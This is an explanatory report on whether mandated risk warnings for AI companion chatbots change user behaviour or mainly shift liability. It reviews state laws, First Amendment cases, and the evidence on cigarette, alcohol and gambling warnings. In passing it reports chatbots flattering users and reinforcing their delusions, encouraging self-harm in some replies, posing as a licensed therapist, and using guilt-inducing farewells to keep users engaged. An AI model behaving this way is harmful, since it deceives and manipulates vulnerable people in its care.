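# Would risk warnings to chatbot users change behaviour or only shift liability?

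## What is a risk warning to chatbot users, and how is it supposed to prevent harm?

A risk warning is a notice that names a danger of using a product. Cigarette packets, alcohol labels and gambling advertisements have carried such notices for years. Some lawmakers, plaintiffs and researchers now want them on AI companions, which are chatbots designed or used for an ongoing friendly, romantic or supportive relationship. The simplest form is a banner on a web page. *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), a New York State Assembly bill that went to committee that December, would require any business operating a companion chatbot in the state to display a clear and conspicuous warning on the website that hosts it. The warning would have to state that the chatbot "can foster dependency and carries a psychological risk".

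A warning banner might lead some users to change their habits, so that fewer of them come to harm. Or users might carry on as before, while the company gains a better defence when one of them sues. Both could also happen at once, and nobody can tell from the banner's wording how large each effect would be relative to the other.

### Four kinds of notice

Debates about chatbot warnings often run together four notices that do different jobs.

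An AI disclosure only corrects the mistaken belief that the user is talking to a human. Many people grow attached to a companion they know is software, and a disclosure gives them no new information. A risk warning, like the New York banner, names a danger such as emotional dependence.

A break reminder is a message during a long session that suggests stopping for a while. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced gentle reminders of this kind in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). A reminder prompts the user to do one small thing at a moment when they could do it, and it need not mention any danger.

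A crisis referral directs someone who appears to be in danger to a helpline or other human help. In one example published by OpenAI, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model's reply denies that this is possible, offers calming exercises, suggests talking to a professional or a trusted friend, and gives 988, the American crisis line. Such a message reaches only users whose words the software detects as a sign of trouble, whereas the New York banner would go to every visitor, most of whom are in no trouble.

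Because of these differences, an experiment showing that break reminders shorten sessions would not establish whether a banner about dependence has any effect.

### The harms and how common they are

Four harms come up most often: emotional dependence, isolation from other people, reinforced delusions, and self-harm, including suicide. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes emotional dependence as intense need and craving, together with self-deception, unhealthy submission and lasting negative feelings. Chatbots reinforce delusions through sycophancy, a tendency to agree with and flatter users even when those users are wrong. A chatbot may confirm a person's false and frightening belief at any hour, for as long as the person keeps typing.

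JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the Virginia legislature's commission on technology and science, describes a study of more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who said that long chatbot use had severely harmed them. When these users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the replies discouraged self-harm in only 56.4% of cases and facilitated or encouraged it in almost 10%. The researchers chose these people because they reported harm, so the percentages don't show how often chatbots respond this way in ordinary use.

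Estimates of how many people are exposed depend heavily on the question asked. More than a billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI figures that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI披露ChatGPT全球10亿用户画像* (2026). *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 5,119 adults, found that about half of adults in the United States use chatbots. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) found that only 10% of adults use them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Yet Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) found that 27% of adult internet users have significant social or emotional interactions with AI, and that a third of that group consider the AI a friend. The figures are higher among young people. In a Gallup survey of about 16,000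 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% had used AI as a companion, as Gault (2026) reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*.

Part of the spread probably comes from people not applying the label to themselves. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, a service where people talk with invented personas. 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner" when describing the relationship in their own words.

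The best-known estimates of serious problems among chatbot users come from OpenAI's own monitoring in October 2025. In a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. Bengio and colleagues convert the 0.07% into roughly 490,000 people a week. The news site Platformer assumed 800 million weekly users and got 560,000, with 1.2 million in each of the other groups. The groups overlap, so adding them together would count some people more than once. OpenAI also cautioned that its detection produces false alarms, as any test for a rare condition does, and that its estimates might change substantially.

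### Do chatbots cause these harms?

None of these counts shows that a chatbot made anyone ill. People in distress look for someone or something to talk to, so some would appear in the records of any service this large even if it did them no harm. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reported that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI turn to it for help with mental health, as do almost half of those in severe distress.

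Bengio and colleagues found no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental-health problem. They judged the research on AI companions to be mixed, with some studies linking heavy use to more loneliness and others reporting less loneliness or no measurable effect. They also cited work suggesting that existing vulnerabilities lead people to heavier use.

In a survey by Zhang and colleagues, users who named companionship as their main purpose reported lower well-being, with a coefficient of −0.48 on a standardised scale and a 95% confidence interval from −0.70 to −0.25. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. The whole interval here is below zero, so chance is a poor explanation for the pattern. But companion chatbots may make people unhappy, or unhappy people may seek them out, and the interval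 does not distinguish between these explanations.

A randomised experiment can show cause and effect. Researchers assign people to groups at random, so the groups start out alike on average, and a later difference too large for chance must come from what the researchers had them do. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 adults either to chat with the companion Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. They found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships, meaning that they could not distinguish any difference between the groups from chance. This does not show that there was no effect.

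An experiment of this size also provides almost no evidence about the rarest harms. If 0.07% of people show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, only about one in eight groups of 183 would include such a person. Larger trials can help measure more common effects. JCOTS describes one with 3,000 participants in which those who talked with a sycophantic AI became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. Some chatbot behaviour therefore seems likely to harm some users, but there is no good estimate of how many.

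### From notice to harm reduction

Even if the danger is real, a warning works only if the user sees it, understands it, believes it, thinks it applies to them and acts on it, and if that action then reduces the harm. The New York banner could fail at any of these steps.

Some users may never see the warning, because the bill puts it on a website and someone who opens a phone app may never visit that website. Those who see it may not understand it, since "a psychological risk" leaves out what the risk is, how likely it is and what its early signs look like. Users may also doubt a warning that doesn't match their own experience. Gottfried and colleagues found that few Americans think chatbots affect their happiness or relationships, for better or worse.

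Users may find it even harder to recognise that the warning applies to them. Someone who confides in a Character.AI "friend" every night but thinks of the service as entertainment can sincerely conclude that a notice about companions is meant for other people. The banner also doesn't suggest anything to do, and the obvious step, using the companion less, is difficult for users who are dependent on it.

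The last link, from changed behaviour to reduced harm, gets the least attention. Zhang and colleagues found that more intensive chatbot use overall was associated with higher well-being, while companionship use was associated with lower well-being. If that pattern is causal, a user who responds to a warning by cutting all chatbot use may have changed how much they use chatbots when the problem was what they used them for. And if loneliness came before the companionship use, stopping that use would not relieve it.

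Losses at each step multiply, as the invented rates below illustrate. The example starts with 10,000 users who would be harmed without a warning, and each percentage applies only to the people who got through the previous step.

| Step | Invented rate | Users remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the warning | 60% | 6,000 |
| Understands it | 80% | 4,800 |
| Believes it | 70% | 3,360 |
| Takes it as personal | 30% | 1,008 |
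| Acts on it | 25% | 252 |
| The act prevents the harm | 40% | 101 |

About 1% of the group escapes harm, although no single rate in the table looks hopeless. Even if 80% of people passed each of the six steps, only 26% would get through them all. A banner so large that everybody saw it would raise the final figure from 101 to 168 at most. Doubling the share who act, from 25% to 50%, would raise it to 202.

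A 1% reduction might still justify a banner that costs almost nothing, provided the banner does no damage of its own. But a change to the product skips most of this chain. When OpenAI retrained its model, it estimated that replies falling short of its standards became 65% to 80% less frequent across several mental-health areas, and no user had to read or believe anything for that to happen. (Those figures count replies. How many people the change spared is another matter.)

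Researchers can measure a warning at any link of the chain, and the choice matters a great deal. A study in which people remember the banner supports the first step and says little about the last. To compare results across studies, researchers often use the effect size *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely individuals vary:

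*d* = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

If unwarned users chat for 10 hours a week on average and warned users for 9, with a standard deviation of 5 hours, the effect size *d* is 0.2, which researchers usually call small. If the hours follow a bell curve, the average warned user still chats for longer than about 42% of unwarned users do.

### Who bears the cost

Someone who believes a product injured them can sue the company for damages. According to JCOTS, OpenAI faced five lawsuits over deaths by November 2025. OpenAI has reported that a court coordinated a number of mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California.

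If a companion chatbot answers a user's goodbye with "I'll miss you", so that leaving feels unkind, two kinds of legal claim matter most. A failure-to-warn claim holds that the product was unsafe because its maker did not adequately warn of a foreseeable risk, in this case dependence. A design-defect claim holds that the product was unsafe because of how it worked, and that the company should have built it without the guilt-inducing farewell, whatever the warnings said. A warning banner directly addresses the first claim but does not change the farewell at issue in the second.

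A warning shifts liability if the same harm occurs but users bear more of its cost. In an invented example, 100 harmed users each lose $50,000 in treatment and missed work, or $5 million in total. Without a warning, the company pays $2 million and the users bear $3 million. With a warning, more users lose their cases, so the company pays $500,000 and the users bear $4.5 million. If the warning also led 20 of the 100 to stop in time, the total loss would fall to $4 million. If the company still paid $500,000, the users would bear $3.5 million, which is more than the $3 million they bore without a warning.

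## Which warnings do laws require, and can governments compel them?

By September 2026 twelve American states had passed laws on AI companions, but very few of their provisions require risk warnings. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all twelve require companies to disclose clearly that the user is talking to an AI, and to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to help. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii are already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

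Beyond those duties, the states differ. Some require the AI disclosure only at the start of a conversation, while others require companies to repeat it. Washington also requires companies to stop their chatbots from claiming to be human. Several states extend the crisis protocol to eating disorders or violence, and Oregon requires further intervention when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources. These rules can help people who are confused about what they are talking to or already in danger, but they offer little to a lonely adult who knows the companion is software and is slowly giving up on other people.

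### What New York and California require

New York's first companion law took effect in November 2025 and covers users of every age. The company must tell users that they are not communicating with a human. It must give this notice at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. Someone who talks to a companion from six in the evening until one in the morning gets the notice three times, with no mention of dependence.

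California's first law, SB 243, is narrower for adults and more demanding for children. The California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, describes its duties. A company must tell adults that a companion is an AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise mistake it for a human. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose this. It must also remind the minor to take a break, and that the companion is not human, at least every three hours of continuing use. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees.

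SB 243 also requires companies to disclose that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors". This is the closest thing to a risk warning in either law, but it leaves out which minors and why, so a parent cannot tell whether the worry is sexual content, dependence or self-harm. The break reminder also has a gap, because a teenager who chats for two and three-quarter hours every night would never see it.

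Unlike either law, New York bill A9317 would warn every visitor of a specific danger, with a banner about dependency and psychological risk. The New York State Assembly text covers chatbots whose main function is to simulate a relationship, and also those that draw on earlier conversations when they simulate one. "Relationship" includes professional, therapeutic and adversarial ones, so a general assistant with a memory might qualify. The company would have to offer the warning in every language in which the companion is set to communicate. But the text sets no penalty of its own, and it lets the company choose the banner's size as long as the banner is clear, conspicuous and prominent.

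A9317 was not among the twelve laws that Tobey and colleagues counted nine months after the bill was introduced. Any bill that hasn't passed when New York's 2025–2026 session ends will lapse, and a supporter would have to reintroduce it.

### The turn to design rules

In the autumn of 2026 both states moved towards regulating what companions do, at least with children. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 1119 on 10 September. The version that the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee considered in April would have required companies to assess the risks their companions pose to children, reduce those risks and submit to independent audits. Companies would also have had to set default time limits that only a parent could change and prevent overly sycophantic replies.

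That version still included warnings. Its list of safeguards for children included usage reminders, "age-appropriate risk prompts" and other features related to the risks that the company had documented. A risk prompt is a risk warning, and one based on a company's own findings could be much more precise than a banner about "a psychological risk". Legislators had several more months to amend the wording before Newsom signed the bill.

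New York's S9051B goes further and restricts what chatbots may say to children. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January. According to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), it defines a dozen "unsafe" features that companies may not use with anyone under 18. A companion chatbot may not suggest to a child that it is a real person with emotions, or that it has a real relationship with the child. Answering a 15-year-old's goodbye with "I'll miss you" could break this rule. The ban also covers flattery, sexually explicit material and encouragement of secrecy. The attorney general can sue for damages, and a court could shut the chatbot down.

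Rules like these work even if the child reads nothing, but it is hard to define what they prohibit. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection and AI governance, said that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined, so companies have to guess when ordinary responsiveness becomes illegal. Adults don't get this protection, though in New York they still get a reminder every three hours that they are talking to a machine.

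### Is disclosure worth requiring?

The case for AI disclosure is modest but sound. Some chatbots pass themselves off as something else. Pennsylvania, for example, sued Character.AI in May 2026, alleging that one of its chatbots had posed as a licensed mental-health professional. Children are also more likely than adults to confuse the imaginary with the real. A disclosure costs almost nothing, and a company can hardly argue that it is untrue.

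Most users may not need to be told that a chatbot isn't human. *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (Oduro, 2026) draws on more than a year of research at Data & Society, a research institute that interviewed users, therapists and developers about emotional support from chatbots. The participants generally knew that they were not talking to a human, and they found comfort in the conversations anyway. These interviews can't establish what share of all users are confused, but they offer a plausible explanation, testable by experiment, for why a disclosure might have no effect on an attached user.

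Oduro still wants notices, but she wants them to describe mental-health risks and the signs of dependence, and to appear during emotionally heavy exchanges. For example, a user who writes that only the companion understands them would see the warning then. The company would need software to detect such moments, and that software would sometimes be wrong. Oduro also wants limits on chatbot design that protect adults as well as children, including a ban on practices that push users to isolate themselves.

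The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, objects to the warnings themselves. In ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, policy analyst Alex Ambrose compares them to cookie banners, which most people click away without reading, and argues that children and many adults don't understand the labels they do read. Ambrose also opposes mandatory break reminders, arguing that streaming services can choose whether to ask viewers if they are still watching.

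The cookie comparison is a fair prediction for a notice that everyone sees every day. It applies less well to a rare message shown at a relevant moment, which is what Oduro has in mind. Ambrose also leaves some room for warnings, encouraging companies to agree on shared standards for "emotional dependency disclosures" and favouring teaching children how unhealthy relationships with technology develop. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether to compel warnings, and American constitutional law strongly affects that question.

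### When a government may dictate a message

The First Amendment limits the government's power to silence people and companies, and also its power to make them speak. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that dictate what a speaker must say, and few laws survive it. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and does so in the least restrictive way.

Courts review commercial disclosure requirements more leniently. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to include that information. Under this rule, a government may make a seller give purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells, if the requirement is reasonably related to the government's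 aim and not unduly burdensome. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to extend this leniency to notices about abortion, but added that it was not questioning health and safety warnings "long considered permissible". Cigarette labels easily fit that description, but chatbot warnings may not, because chatbots hardly existed as a product five years ago.

A risk warning is harder to defend than an AI disclosure, which is about as factual and uncontroversial as a statement can be. A company can deny that the danger exists, and it can also deny that its conversations with users are commercial speech. The closest tests of those arguments so far come from social media.

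### Colorado's defeat

A 2024 Colorado law would have required social media platforms to interrupt users under 18 with notices. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Throws Support Behind Colorado* (2026), platforms could either inform minors about the effects of social media on the developing brain or regularly notify them of how long they had spent on the service and of their use at night. Goldman writes in *Colorado’s Mandatory Social Media “Warning Labels” Are Unconstitutional* that the notices would have started after one hour of use in a day, or at any time between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and repeated every 30 minutes. A teenager who spent four hours on a platform in the afternoon would have seen seven notices, compared with one break reminder for four hours with a companion chatbot under SB 243.

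NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta, TikTok and YouTube, sued before the law took effect. On 6 November 2025, federal judge William Martínez blocked the law in *NetChoice v. Weiser*. He held that *Zauderer* did not apply because the required messages did far more than propose a sale and made companies "opine on the impacts of social media use" on young people's health. Colorado had argued that platforms engage in commerce because they carry advertising. The judge rejected that argument, comparing a platform's selection of posts to a newspaper's editorial page, which also sits next to advertisements.

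Once the judge had decided that, the law failed strict scrutiny. He reasoned that Colorado could have encouraged companies to warn minors voluntarily or informed minors itself. But a state can always run its own campaign, so by this reasoning almost any compelled warning fails once strict scrutiny applies. The alternatives also aren't equivalent in practice, because a poster in a school corridor doesn't reach a teenager who is scrolling at one in the morning.

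Colorado appealed. Its lawyers placed the law within a long tradition of keeping commercial speech accurate, according to MediaPost's *Colorado Urges Court To Reinstate Social Media Warnings*. They later described the required messages as "factual, research-based information", as quoted in MediaPost's *Colorado Battles Tech Group Over Media Warnings* (2026). The cover of a supporting brief from the State of Utah lists 42 other states and the District of Columbia, although California's announcement gave the number of attorneys general as only 18. The Center for Democracy & Technology and allied groups argued that the message fails both parts of the *Zauderer* test, calling it "neither factual nor uncontroversial", according to MediaPost's *Digital Rights Watchdogs Blast Colorado Warning Label Law* (2026).

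Colorado's attorney general dropped the appeal on 2 December 2026, according to WLF's *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2026), a notice from a legal group that had filed a brief supporting NetChoice. The order blocking the law therefore stands. Other states will not get an early appellate ruling that could have helped or hurt them, and the trial judge's decision does not bind judges elsewhere.

### Minnesota's shrinking label

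Minnesota's law is broader than Colorado's because it covers adults. Social media platforms must show a mental-health warning every time a user opens them, and keep it on screen until the user leaves or acknowledges the potential for harm and continues. Users cannot turn the warnings off.

NetChoice's *First Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes the state's first guidelines, from February 2026, which had four pages of labels under headings that included self-esteem, sleep disruption, platform algorithms and infinite scrolling. NetChoice sued in April. On 1 June the health department replaced all four pages with one short message. It begins with an attribution to the state, then reads, "Some studies have shown that too much social media use is linked to" symptoms such as anxiety and depression, and to harm to diet, sleep and body image. It ends with the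 988 crisis line.

Each change makes the label easier to defend. "Some studies" is true even if other studies disagree, "linked to" avoids claiming a cause, and the opening words show whose message it is. NetChoice still objected, pointing out in its complaint that the label omits the names of the studies, the size of the link, contrary findings and how much use is "too much", all of which a user might want to know before acting on the warning.

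The Minnesota legislator Zack Stephenson told MPR News (2026) that the state's social media warning label law serves "a very clear public health interest" and that the industry fights every attempt to hold it accountable. The law was due to take effect on 1 July 2026, but that day Hoggard (2026), in *Minnesota social media warning label law blocked*, reported that it was on hold during the litigation. In August the state asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that there was "little risk that the Act will chill speech", according to MediaPost's *Minnesota Presses Judge To Reject Challenge To Warning Label Mandate* (2026). The judge had not ruled by then.

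Two more states face legal challenges to their social media warnings. According to the California Attorney General, the state's label would link social media to serious mental-health harms and say that it "has not been proven safe" for young people. Bilyk (2026), in *‘No 1st Amend exception for CA’*, reported a First Amendment challenge to the label in late October. Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, announced that NetChoice sued over New York's warnings on 13 November. A state that requires risk warnings on companion chatbots should expect a lawsuit too.

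### Would a companion warning fare any better?

Judge Martínez's reasoning might not apply to companion chatbots. It relied heavily on the idea that a platform expresses itself by selecting and arranging other people's posts, whereas a companion generates its own replies. The customer may also be paying a monthly fee for those replies, which makes them look more like a service, although courts have yet to settle how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words.

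Where the warning appears may also matter. The judge distinguished an earlier appeals-court case about health warnings on pornography sites partly because it concerned landing pages, which are the same for everyone, and not personalised feeds. New York's A9317 would put its banner on the companion's website, and a page that invites people to sign up is close to an advertisement. If courts accepted that comparison, governments could most easily compel the warning on a page that regular users of the phone app may never open. Oduro's warning in the middle of an emotional conversation would reach the right person but would be much harder to defend as part of an advertisement.

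The wording raises a similar problem. The first four messages in the table below resemble ones that states have adopted or proposed, and the last is invented.

| Message | How a company could dispute it | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| You are talking to an AI | Hardly at all | Usually nothing new |
| You have been chatting for three hours | Only if the clock is wrong | The time, but no danger |
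| Some studies link heavy use to depression | By citing studies that found no link | That a danger is possible |
| This companion can foster dependency | By contesting the evidence or the word "dependency" | What the danger is, but not how likely |
| An hour a day doubles your risk of depression | By demanding proof of cause | How large the danger is, and at what level of use |

The last message in the table would be the most useful if it were true, but no state could defend it today. The International AI Safety Report found no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental-health problem, so a court could easily call such a claim controversial. A state can choose a legally safer message from higher in the table, as Minnesota did, but that message is less useful to users. California's phrase "has not been proven safe" involves the same trade-off. It would be accurate for AI companions,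 but also for many things that people do every day without harm.

Design rules do not fully avoid the constitutional problem. Ambrose expects time limits to face First Amendment suits because they restrict access to speech, and a ban on flattery directly regulates what a chatbot says. Voluntary warnings avoid the problem because no government compels them, but the company chooses the wording.

A more promising approach would be to require companies to publish facts about their particular product, such as how often it tries to keep a user who has said goodbye, or how many of its users show signs of dependence. Companies could measure these things without settling whether chatbots cause depression. They would find it awkward to dispute their own figures, although they could still argue that the government had no right to make them publish them. The version of SB 1119 that went before the committee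 in April would have produced some of the data needed. Companies would have sent confidential audit reports to the attorney general, who would have published yearly summaries from 2028 and let qualified researchers study the anonymised data.

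## Have warnings changed behaviour for cigarettes, alcohol and gambling?

Picture warnings on cigarette packs have led some smokers to try to quit, and new labels on alcohol may have reduced sales in one Canadian town. The main experiments on Britain's best-known gambling warning found no reduction in betting.

Most research on warnings measures whether people noticed a label, learned something from it or intend to cut down, rather than whether they changed their behaviour. Asking those questions is much easier than tracking what people do for the next three months. But gains in knowledge and intention often don't lead to changes in behaviour.

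### Cigarettes

The United States was the first country to require warnings on cigarette packs, in 1966. In 2009 Congress also ordered pictures, but tobacco companies sued. In 2012 a federal appeals court ruled against the nine images that the Food and Drug Administration had proposed, saying that the agency had "not provided a shred of evidence" that such warnings reduce smoking.

In *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior*, Brewer, Hall and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 2,149 adult smokers in California and North Carolina to one of two kinds of warning label for four weeks. Participants brought about eight days' supply of cigarettes to each weekly visit, and staff labelled the packs. One group got a text warning already in use, on the side of the pack. The other got a picture of a harm caused by smoking, with new text, across the top half of the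 front and back.

In the picture group, 40% tried to quit for at least a day, compared with 34% in the text group. By the end, 5.7% of the picture group had not smoked for a week, compared with 3.8% of the text group. The 95% confidence interval for that 1.9-point difference is 0.1 to 3.7 points, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate.

The trial also measured intermediate outcomes. The last column below shows the effect size *d*, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

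| Outcome after four weeks | Text | Pictures | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear caused by the warning (1 to 5) | 1.8 | 2.4 | 0.52 |
| Conversations about the warning in the past week | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.27 |
| Intention to quit (1 to 4) | 2.5 | 2.7 | 0.15 |
| Times the smoker went without a cigarette in the past week | 2.5 | 2.7 | 0.09 |
| Perceived likelihood of harm from smoking (1 to 5) | 3.4 | 3.4 | 0.03 |

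The pictures frightened people and got them talking, but had much less effect on their intentions and even less on whether they smoked individual cigarettes. Smokers didn't come to think that smoking was more dangerous, presumably because they already knew the danger, so a warning can apparently change behaviour without teaching people anything new about the risk.

The smokers reported their own attempts to quit, and some may have guessed the purpose of the study. The trial also changed the warning's size and position along with the picture, so nobody can tell which of these mattered. A bigger problem for chatbots is that Brewer and colleagues compared pictures with text, so their trial doesn't estimate the effect of text compared with no warning. The banner in New York's A9317 would be text.

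Strong, Pierce and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers’ Cognitions*, ran a longer trial with a less promising group, 357 daily smokers in San Diego who were not ready to quit. For three months they could buy cigarettes from a study website at a 15% discount. One group got ordinary American packs, another got packs with Australian warning pictures, including a gangrenous foot and throat cancer, and a third got plain olive packs with no branding or picture.

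People with the picture packs enjoyed their cigarettes less and thought about quitting more, by about half a standard deviation compared with ordinary packs. But consumption fell by about two cigarettes a day in all three groups. At the end of the study, 5.5% of the picture group had gone 30 days without smoking, compared with 4.7% of those with ordinary packs. Saliva tests for cotinine, which the body produces from nicotine, showed no difference between the groups. The study itself may have caused the general fall in smoking, because the researchers texted participants twice a day to ask about their smoking.

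These two trials conflict less than they seem to. Each San Diego group had at most 125 people, so the earlier trial's 1.9-point effect would have meant about two extra quitters. Participants also got roughly half their cigarettes elsewhere, without the study's packaging. The trial makes a large effect on quitting unlikely among smokers who don't want to stop, but it can't rule out a small one.

Pooling many studies doesn't settle whether warnings change smoking, because so few of the studies measured it. *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings* (Noar, Hall and colleagues, 2015) combined 37 experiments with 33,613 participants. Pictures did better than text on 20 of 25 psychological outcomes, but only one experiment, with 56 smokers, measured smoking behaviour, and it found no change. A later review, *The effectiveness of graphic health warnings on tobacco products*, examined perceived harm and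 intentions to quit, and only nine of its 35 studies used random assignment.

National data are mixed too. Strong and colleagues cite one analysis in which smoking fell after Canada introduced picture warnings, and another, of 60 countries, that found no such association. Governments often change several tobacco policies at once, so researchers struggle to isolate the effect of the picture warnings.

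### Alcohol

The American alcohol warning label, in force since 1989, is a short text about pregnancy, driving and unspecified health problems. People noticed it. According to the review *Alcohol Health Warning Labels*, those who had seen the label were more likely to have discussed drinking during pregnancy, but this may only be because people who care about the subject pay more attention to labels.

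There is little sign that the label reduced drinking. *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of population-level policies to reduce alcohol use*, a review of reviews, covers one that found no association between mandatory warnings and drinking, although intentions to change did shift. Another found little evidence of a link with consumption. As with the San Diego smokers, the warnings seem to have affected intentions more than behaviour.

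A trial of more ambitious labels began in November 2017 in Whitehorse, the capital of Canada's Yukon territory, where a single government-run shop sells nearly all the alcohol that people take home. The shop replaced its small pregnancy warning with large yellow and red labels. One said that alcohol can cause cancer, including breast and colon cancer. Another gave the national guidelines of no more than 10 standard drinks a week for women and 15 for men. A third, planned for later, would show how many standard drinks were in the container. In *The Effects of Alcohol Warning Labels on Population Alcohol Consumption*, Zhao, Stockwell and colleagues (2020) analysed the sales.

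After a month, alcohol industry bodies complained that the labels were "defaming" their products, and the territory's government halted the study. It later allowed the guideline and standard-drink labels back, but never the cancer warning. The researchers compared sales per person in Whitehorse with earlier sales there and with sales in neighbouring areas that kept the old labels.

| Period | Labels going onto containers | Change in total sales |
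|---|---|---|
| November–December 2017 | Cancer warning, drinking guidelines | −2.3% |
| January–March 2018 | None | −4.2% |
| April–July 2018 | Drinking guidelines, then also standard drinks | −11.4% |
| August–December 2018 | The old pregnancy warning | −11.9% |

Over the whole labelling period, sales fell by 6.3%. That would be a large effect for a label, but the timing makes it harder to attribute to the labels. Sales were lowest after the new labels had gone, and the cancer warning, the most alarming of the three, was on new stock for only a month. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the messages had a cumulative effect and that heavy news coverage of the dispute reinforced them. Something else in Whitehorse that year could also have reduced sales. Sales did not fall similarly in rural Yukon, which makes a territory-wide cause less likely, but this comparison cannot distinguish a purely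 local cause from an effect of the labels.

Sales of products without the new labels, such as very small bottles, rose by 6.9%, possibly because some customers were avoiding the warnings. But unlabelled sales rose only from 0.82 to 0.88 standard drinks per person per month, while labelled sales fell from 44.5 to 41.5, so switching within the shop explains almost none of the drop. People may have bought more in bars or elsewhere, since liquor stores accounted for only about two-thirds of recorded alcohol sales in the two territories studied.

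Hobin, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Alcohol Labels as a Tool to Communicate Cancer Risk to Drinkers*, surveyed 2,049 customers in Whitehorse and in Yellowknife, a city in the neighbouring Northwest Territories that kept its usual labels. Two months after the cancer warning stopped in Whitehorse, the share of customers who could recall it without a prompt had risen by 24.2 percentage points there and 0.6 in Yellowknife. But the share who knew that alcohol can cause cancer rose by similar amounts in both cities, 12.1 points in Whitehorse and 11.6 in Yellowknife.

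The researchers describe this as a 10% greater increase in Whitehorse, based on an odds ratio of 1.1. The 95% confidence interval is 0.7 to 1.5, which includes 1, or no difference. They think the likely reason is that news of the industry's campaign against the label also reached Yellowknife. If so, the campaign did more than the label to publicise the link between alcohol and cancer.

The Yukon study is the most encouraging evidence on alcohol labels from ordinary shopping, but it is only suggestive. *Impacts of alcohol health warning labels in a real-world setting* (Kokole, Neufeld and colleagues, 2026) describes plans for a stronger test, a randomised trial with supermarket customers in Barcelona.

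### Gambling

Gambling is a closer comparison for a companion chatbot than alcohol or cigarettes. The product runs on a screen, responds to what the customer does and keeps offering another round. A warning can appear during play, while the customer can still stop.

Britain's best-known gambling warning, "When the fun stops, stop", came from the industry. Four of the country's largest gambling companies set up the body that launched it in 2015, according to the campaign analysis *When the Fun Stops, Stop*. The slogan appeared in betting shops, on websites and in advertisements for years before anyone published a good test of whether it changed how people bet.

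For *Impact of the "when the fun stops, stop" safer gambling message*, Newall, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues (2022) ran three online experiments in which British gamblers could bet real money on football or virtual roulette. In the second and third, participants received a £3 bonus for completing an earlier task and could keep it or gamble as much of it as they liked (Newall, 2020). The researchers had fixed their main analysis in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favourable result afterwards.

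The review *What is known about population level programs designed to address gambling-related harm* reports that, in the first experiment, 254 people who saw the message placed 41.3% of the bets open to them, compared with 37.8% for the 252 people who didn't see it. The odds ratio was 1.22 (95% interval 0.93 to 1.61), so chance could explain the difference, and the data are compatible with anything from a reduction of about 7% in the odds of betting to an increase of about 61%. In the roulette experiment, people who saw the slogan on its usual yellow background bet about 3.6% more of their available money than those who saw no message, although the interval reached down to zero. A black-and-white version made no clear difference. The third experiment, on football like the first, found no credible difference either.

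These experiments used short sessions and small stakes, and they measured betting only while the message was on the screen. They would miss an effect on someone who saw the slogan on Saturday and decided not to open the app on Sunday. But they were randomised and measured behaviour directly, and they do not support the idea that the slogan protects people.

The slogan "When the fun stops, stop" may have failed largely because of its wording. It doesn't mention losses or odds, and it relies on gamblers to judge when the fun has stopped, which is hard for someone chasing a loss. The slogan's failure doesn't show that every gambling warning would fail, and the British government has planned to replace the industry's slogans with independently designed messages.

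### Social media

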